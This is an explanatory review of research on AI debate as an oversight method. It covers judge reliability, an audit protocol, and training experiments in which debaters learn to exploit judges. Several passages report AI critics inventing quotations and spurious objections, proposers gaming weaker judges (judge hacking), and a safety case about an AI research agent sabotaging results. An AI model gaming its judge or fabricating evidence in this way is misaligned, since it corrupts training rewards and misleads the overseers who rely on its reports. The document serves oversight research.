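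Two transcripts show what checking a critique involves. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. For *n* nodes the total can't be below 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critique, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it itself. It then tried a case that neither debater had used, with three nodes and a total of 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

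In the other, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0. The program printed 4, but the right output was 1. The gpt-oss judge produced a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, though the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the critic's objection and reported 99% confidence.

The judges' mistakes differed by task. When they endorsed a wrong puzzle answer, they had nearly always accepted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the answer followed it. On code, the two judges that gained nothing from debate mostly restated what a debater claimed.

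The rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairs that debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, the rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its score did not improve. If a judge doesn't check the first critique, giving it more to read is unlikely to help.

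### A judge can check and still follow the critic

The verification rates may make the judges look more independent than they were. The rates come from a questionnaire that Claude Opus filled in about each transcript, and nobody compared its answers with a human reader's. They also cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases where a judge reached a wrong verdict by following the critic.

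The June update reports how the judges did on code when the critic was wrong. The table gives the judge's recall, a measure of how often it classified answers correctly:

| Debater / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Elasky and colleagues go too far in describing this as probably "just rubber stamping", because a judge that only copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would have made more mistakes anyway. Still, the 35B Qwen judge had the largest drop despite a verification rate of about 98%. It may have checked the critic's point carefully without looking for anything the critic had missed.

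In the three pairs that debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. A separate judge is meant to catch a critic that can't be trusted. These experiments didn't test that, since the instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review and the critic did best by being right.

The update also adds three pairs on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy for two of them. One was gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code, so a result in one subject may not hold in another. Its judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, so debate came out ahead only because the consultant's speeches lowered the score. A test of a judge should therefore compare its verdicts after a debate with its verdicts on the answer alone.

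### Why the judge's prior belief matters

A judge may also have an answer before the debate starts. If its final answer is correct, it may have had that answer already, and if not, it may have kept a wrong answer despite a good argument against it. Researchers can identify these cases by asking the judge for its answer before and after the debate.

Carro and colleagues did this with 507 people and several AI models, in a study led from the University of Buenos Aires and accepted at NeurIPS. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who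 believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false claim.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 participants who judged alone and answered the same question before and after a debate. Another 80 questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell slightly. The rest took part in group discussions or answered a related question after the debate.

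| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The changes of mind are better evidence for debate than the final accuracies, whose difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small. About as many people, or more, changed their answers after consultancy as after debate, but those who changed after consultancy were as likely to move away from the truth as toward it. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did.

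Most of the improvement came from people who had started with a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after the debate, so most of them still gave the wrong answer. Accuracy among those who had started with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The groups are too small for either change to be statistically significant on its own.

The results for AI judges varied by model. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debates, so a debate could add little.

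The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. After Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, its accuracy on a question about a related claim rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with a false one. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, which went from 51.8% to 51.0%. Reading both sides had strengthened the belief the model was given. A lone consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one, which suggests that the model deferred to the consultant.

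These instructed beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The models were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some may have just followed the first instruction. Not every model became more entrenched, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when assigned a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Using several judges helped people more than models. Carro and colleagues later sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussion made human judges more confident but no more accurate. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did worse when they had to reach a consensus, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

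Kenton and colleagues found similarly mixed results across nine tasks in 2024. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate as a judge than when it answered alone, made no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weaker Gemma 7B less accurate. Consultants who chose which answer to defend convinced judges about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, in which case training them to judge might help.

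### A test to run before relying on a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of labeled questions before using debate to assign rewards. A fuller test would also show whether the judge can resist a bad critique:

1. Collect questions like those the judge will face, with answers that someone has verified, and have the debater answer them.
2. Ask the judge to accept or reject each answer before it sees a critique.
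3. Ask the critic to accept or reject the same answers.
4. Show the critiques to a fresh copy of the judge and ask for its verdicts.
5. Code a sample of the judge's explanations for independent checks, including explanations of wrong verdicts.
6. Replace some of the critiques with false ones and repeat step 4.
7. Apply a decision rule written down before the test.

The labels that mark solutions right or wrong need checking first. Elasky and colleagues used AI models to review BigCodeBench, a popular collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and found possible faults in 57% of them. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. January 1 to January 10 should give ten days, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, so the test marked the debaters and the judge wrong. In the most discouraging of Elasky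 and colleagues' earlier results, a judge endorsed 90% of the solutions labelled wrong after reading debates. They now attribute much of that result to faults like this one.

A debate can also reach the correct final answer through a bad argument. In one mathematics debate, the answer was right, but the critic had approved the crucial step without verifying it. Some of the labels should apply to individual steps, to test whether the judge checks the reasoning.

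Here is an invented example with 200 answers, 120 of them correct and 80 wrong:

| Invented results | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 108 | 12 | 48 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Critic | 110 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0.84 |
| Judge with critique | 109 | 11 | 24 | 56 | 0.81 |

Without a critique, the judge's score for the correct answers is 2 × 108 / (2 × 108 + 48 + 12) = 0.78. Its score for the wrong answers is 2 × 32 / (2 × 32 + 12 + 48) = 0.52. Its overall score is the average of the two, 0.65.

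The critic is much better than the judge, and the judge improves by 16 points when it reads the critiques, so debate appears to work overall. Suppose the auditor now looks at the 30 answers that the critic got wrong. The judge was right about 15 of them on its own but only 6 after reading the critiques. It gave up correct verdicts because the critic disagreed. The tendency of critics to err on harder questions can't explain the drop, since both figures cover the same 30 answers.

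The coded explanations might show how this happened. Suppose, in another invented example, that the judge made a real check in 40 of 50 explanations when it worked alone, but in only 18 of 50 when it had a critique. The coder has to confirm that each check is real, because a model can make up a table of test results, as gpt-oss did. For code, the coder can do this by running the program. Two people should independently code at least some of the explanations, so that the auditor knows how far they agree.

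False critiques directly test whether the judge checks arguments or repeats them. They should include invented objections to correct answers and approvals of wrong ones, and they should resemble the critic's real mistakes. In the code experiments, critics sometimes rejected a correct program after tracing it wrongly, for example by skipping a line that updated a counter. A judge that traces the program itself will notice the skipped line.

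*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also used planted gaps. Its judges decided whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of which documents had been replaced. When the record was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention any problem. When a label warned that the record might be unreliable, three of the four judges performed nearly as they had without the record, and they raised false alarms about as often. An auditor could try labeling critiques in the same way.

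A reasonable rule would be to rely on the judge only if all of these hold:

- The critic scores clearly higher than the judge does alone.
- The judge scores clearly higher with critiques than without them.
- The judge makes real checks at least as often with critiques as without them.
- False critiques don't reduce the judge's accuracy by more than a margin set in advance.

The invented judge meets the first two requirements but fails the third. It also did badly on the critic's real mistakes, so it would probably fail the fourth. The auditor needs a different judge unless they trust the critic, in which case it would be simpler to use the critic's verdicts, which scored higher than the judge's.

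A test needs enough questions to show a clear advantage. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's gain of 14.0 points ran from 6.1 to 22.7. With 976 programming problems, the interval for the same gain ran from 10.5 to 17.8. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed in a test of 100 questions.

The evidence for the rule is limited and comes mostly from five pairs of models on tasks with known answers. The two pairs that gained nothing from debate failed both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions, so we can't tell which mattered more. The pairs that debate helped were also the most capable. Training debaters against the judge could also change the judge's results, so an auditor would have to repeat the test during training.

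Open-ended questions have no labels, but an auditor could create some by planting known flaws in otherwise sound arguments, for instance by removing the comparison with other streets from a good case for the Mill Street lanes. A judge that notices the missing comparison may still overlook a flaw that nobody thought to plant. No experiment has yet shown that a critic's advantage and a high verification rate predict good verdicts on open-ended questions.

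## Repeating the check while debaters are trained to win

A judge that checks arguments well before the debaters are trained may do badly afterwards, because training changes the arguments it has to check. Each update makes a debater more likely to write the kinds of arguments that have won before. If a debater happens to exploit a weakness in the judge, such as a tendency to accept confident statements, it will win slightly more often and learn to keep exploiting that weakness, a behavior researchers call judge hacking.

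An untrained debater has had no chance to learn such tricks, so an audit of its arguments can't show how the judge will cope with a trained one. Guan and Hou's experiment with prover-estimator debate couldn't show this either, since the prover hardly learned anything.

### Training against a weaker judge

The most informative test so far is from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as the rewards for training another. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept fixed throughout training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly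 below that rate and soon passed it.

A debate had four steps:

1. The proposer wrote a solution that ended in a final answer.
2. The critic, which was the same model with different instructions, wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, *r*, was the share of the eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favored the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

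The team compared this with a baseline that had no critic, which amounts to open consultancy used as a training method. In a third version, they replaced the judge's verdict with a program's check of each final answer against the known one. This gives a rough upper limit on what training could achieve. In the other two versions, the team used the known answers only to measure progress.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

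Since plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything, the team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge, around 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects.

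Suppose a proposer gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make all its answers more convincing:

| Invented results | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 0.58 |
| Late in training | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 0.29 |

For the second row, the numerator is 68 × 6 − 24 × 2 = 360. The denominator is the square root of 92 × 70 × 30 × 8, which is about 1,243, so the MCC is 0.29. The proposer's average reward has risen from 0.73 to 0.92, although it solves no more problems than before. Someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

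### How the judge held up

Accuracy on new problems peaked at these levels:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers, a gain of only two points. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

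After accuracy peaked, the baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy and MCC stayed stable for much longer. This difference matters more than the peak itself because, on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so a developer would probably train the baseline for too long.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. This gave the proposer in a debate less opportunity to learn anything, including how to exploit the judge, in the same number of steps. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how the baseline would have done at the lower rate.

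A test with a weakened judge offers some evidence that the debate itself helps. The team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The judge then stayed most reliable when the proposer could reply to the critic, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. Allowing a reply had not helped the full-strength judge.

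In the baseline, the judge's responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the course of training, and they increasingly repeated the proposer's steps. One example from late in training is a problem about a boss who puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, while the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, the secretary has already typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

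The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or the boss might deliver it halfway through the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. The judge restated the argument in its own words, made the same assumption and approved the answer.

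### What the reward encouraged

Critics told to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training. But they received more reward when the judge ruled against the proposer, and by late in training they rarely conceded and behaved the same way as critics told simply to argue against the solution. An audit of an untrained critic may therefore mostly measure how well it follows instructions that training will override.

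This can also help the auditor. When the team told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. A model that had learned to mislead during earlier training, rather than only being told to, might be harder to correct.

With the full-strength judge, trained critics mostly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, or quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the judge was weakened, they routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The weakened judge was easily swayed, even though it could see the solution. Simply searching the solution for each quotation would have exposed the invented ones.

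Debaters could also win by writing more. In early experiments without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Word limits stopped this but reduced clarity. The team thinks debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the debaters.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports an attempt to make solutions easier to check. The proposer had to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could assess one short step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The team suspects that keeping to the format left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

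This result is evidence that visible structure alone does not prevent judge hacking. It is weaker evidence against structured debate, because the test had no critic. OpenAI's rules separated the claims so that an opponent could attack a particular one. In this test, only the judge could use the steps, and nothing made it check them.

Showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred also failed. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. In the earlier debates about stories, most of the benefit came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. But one of those answers was always right, whereas two solutions by the same model may both be wrong, and the one the judge prefers still earns the full reward.

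In all these experiments, the verdict depended on the final answer, not the reasoning, so training never directly rewarded checking the steps correctly. A critic that found a serious gap in a solution was not entitled to the reward if the answer was right. The proposer gained nothing by replacing a lucky guess with a proof unless the proof persuaded the judge.

The rule also made the judge's work harder. Once the judge accepts that a step is wrong, it can't trust the proposer's answer, but the answer may still be right. The judge may have to solve the whole problem itself to find out, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

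Some flaws do prove an answer wrong, even without showing what the right one is. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic pointed out, within its 100 words, that no positive numbers produce the value the proposer gave.

Detecting a wrong answer is also easier than convincing the judge that it is wrong. In a separate experiment, the team trained only the critic and used known answers to reward it. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well itself, but improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too hard to persuade.

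### When answers improve and the judge gets worse

A similar training experiment from about the same time had a less reassuring result. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference partly to the choice of task. The other experiment used easier mathematics problems, and its Qwen3 model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly. The experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably to leave it room to improve. Google DeepMind's model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions.

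A proposer can still learn from a judge that is getting worse, because training typically compares several attempts at the same problem, and the judge only has to favor the correct ones on average. Suppose a harsh critic has made the judge reject most answers, accepting only 20% of correct ones and 5% of wrong ones. A correct answer still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Google DeepMind's team saw something similar when it told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as before.

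So better answers don't show that the judge is checking arguments properly. A developer who only wants a better proposer may accept that, but an auditor who relied on this judge's verdicts would reject 80% of the correct answers.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, studied the same question in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes several versions of a text and the experimenter keeps the one that the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training, and the experimenter can adjust the pressure separately for each debater.

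For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. The judge, usually a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best by score, the chance that best-of-*n* selection picks the one in position *k* is:

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

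With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being picked when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. The same formula applies in reverse to the critic, so the critiques that lower the score most are the most likely to be picked.

When there was no critic on programming problems, stronger selection made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on proofs in Lean. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones.

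This seems to conflict with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which reports that in preliminary tests, critics brought no improvement over the baseline if they did not learn alongside the proposer. A possible explanation is that best-of-*n* selection treats each problem separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on all of them, while a proposer in training can learn over many updates what a fixed critic tends to miss.

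Google DeepMind's results suggest that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on known answers. The team thinks this may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Arcadia's ordinary critic may also have been stronger than it sounds. A follow-up comment on the study reports that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critiques added little in most settings. A training run with a single fixed critic would not have the benefit of that averaging.

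The study is small. The main experiments covered 28 problems, and a full set of solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per problem. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. Small benefits from a better critic could have gone unnoticed.

One of Arcadia's examples shows why an auditor should check even a critique that leads to the right verdict. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. The critic tested the formula on a network with a center connected to two endpoints, starting at the center. The formula gives 6, and the critic objected that the right answer is 4. The right answer is 5, because the first move always reaches one endpoint and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The critic was right that the formula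 is wrong but miscalculated the answer. The judge gave the program no chance of being correct, so in training this critique would have earned the full reward.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that trained models to write solutions a weaker model could check. The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A small verifier learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model was then trained both as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

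The effect carried over to people working under time pressure, who became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones as training went on. The method therefore also produced a model better at fooling people. Unlike Google DeepMind's judge, this verifier kept learning, which requires a supply of problems with known answers.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that training for solutions that were easy to check gave an accuracy of about 60%, compared with about 80% when training only for correct answers. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Training only for correct answers, however, made the solutions harder for people to evaluate.

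Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. They first trained one model only to solve problems. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the answers. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a method similar to the older one.

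The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason privately before writing. For an auditor, translation raises the same concern as a generous argument extractor, because the translator has to preserve the answer but not the reasoning. It could replace a bad argument with a good one that the solver never used.

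### What to monitor during training

An auditor can repeat the test for an untrained pair of debater and judge at regular intervals, but three measurements are worth taking more often:

- **The judge's reliability on labeled questions.** The auditor should keep some questions with known answers out of training and track the judge's MCC on them. It also helps to count the two kinds of error separately. Accepting more wrong answers suggests that the proposer is exploiting the judge, while rejecting more correct ones suggests that the critic is.
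- **The length of the judge's own reasoning.** This needs no labels, so it also works on open-ended questions. A steady fall is a reason to read the judge's explanations and see whether it still does any checking of its own.
- **Fabrication in sampled critiques.** A program can check quotations against the solution. A person or a separate model should check what the critic claims about the problem and redo its calculations. The sample should include critiques that led to correct verdicts.

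The trend in MCC may matter more than its level. When the proposer could reply, the weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell about as slowly as the full-strength judge's did in ordinary debate, and the final accuracies were similar.

If tricks carry over easily between questions, as Google DeepMind's results suggest, those that debaters learn on unlabeled questions should often show up on the labeled ones too. This is less certain if the labeled questions are all mathematics and the unlabeled ones are about policy. The auditor shouldn't use these measurements as rewards, because the debaters would then learn to satisfy them. If the auditor uses them to decide when to stop training, a second set of labeled questions can show whether that was a good choice.

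Win rates between the debaters are less useful because they can stay level while both sides change, each adapting to the other. Google DeepMind's team therefore also matched debaters from one stage of training with opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. But these matches measure only success with the judge, so an improvement could mean better arguments or better ways to trick the judge.

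### What a safety case needs from these checks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
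2. A system that plays well gives correct answers, except in a small share of cases.
3. That share does not grow much while the company uses the system.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim requires a limit on the judge's systematic errors, which debaters can learn to exploit. The sketch proposes trial debates on topics such as mathematics, where developers can compare verdicts with known answers, but notes that the results may not carry over to other topics. In practice, a model would imitate the human judges, so developers would also need to limit its errors in predicting their verdicts. Google DeepMind's baseline shows why measuring the judge's errors once, before training, isn't enough.

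For the first claim, developers need evidence that the debaters are not deliberately avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One proposed test is to continue training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably had no strong objections left to find. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the critic may have found real flaws or learned to fool the judge. Labeled questions and checks for fabrication would help distinguish these cases.

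The third claim relies on training that continues while the system is in use, so the monitoring has to continue too. According to the sketch, current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind, and nobody knows how to guarantee that debaters have explored their best strategies.

The sketch adds another safeguard for the agent's finished research papers. A version of the model would debate each paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. But a paper could still pass every debate if it has a kind of flaw that the judge consistently overlooks.
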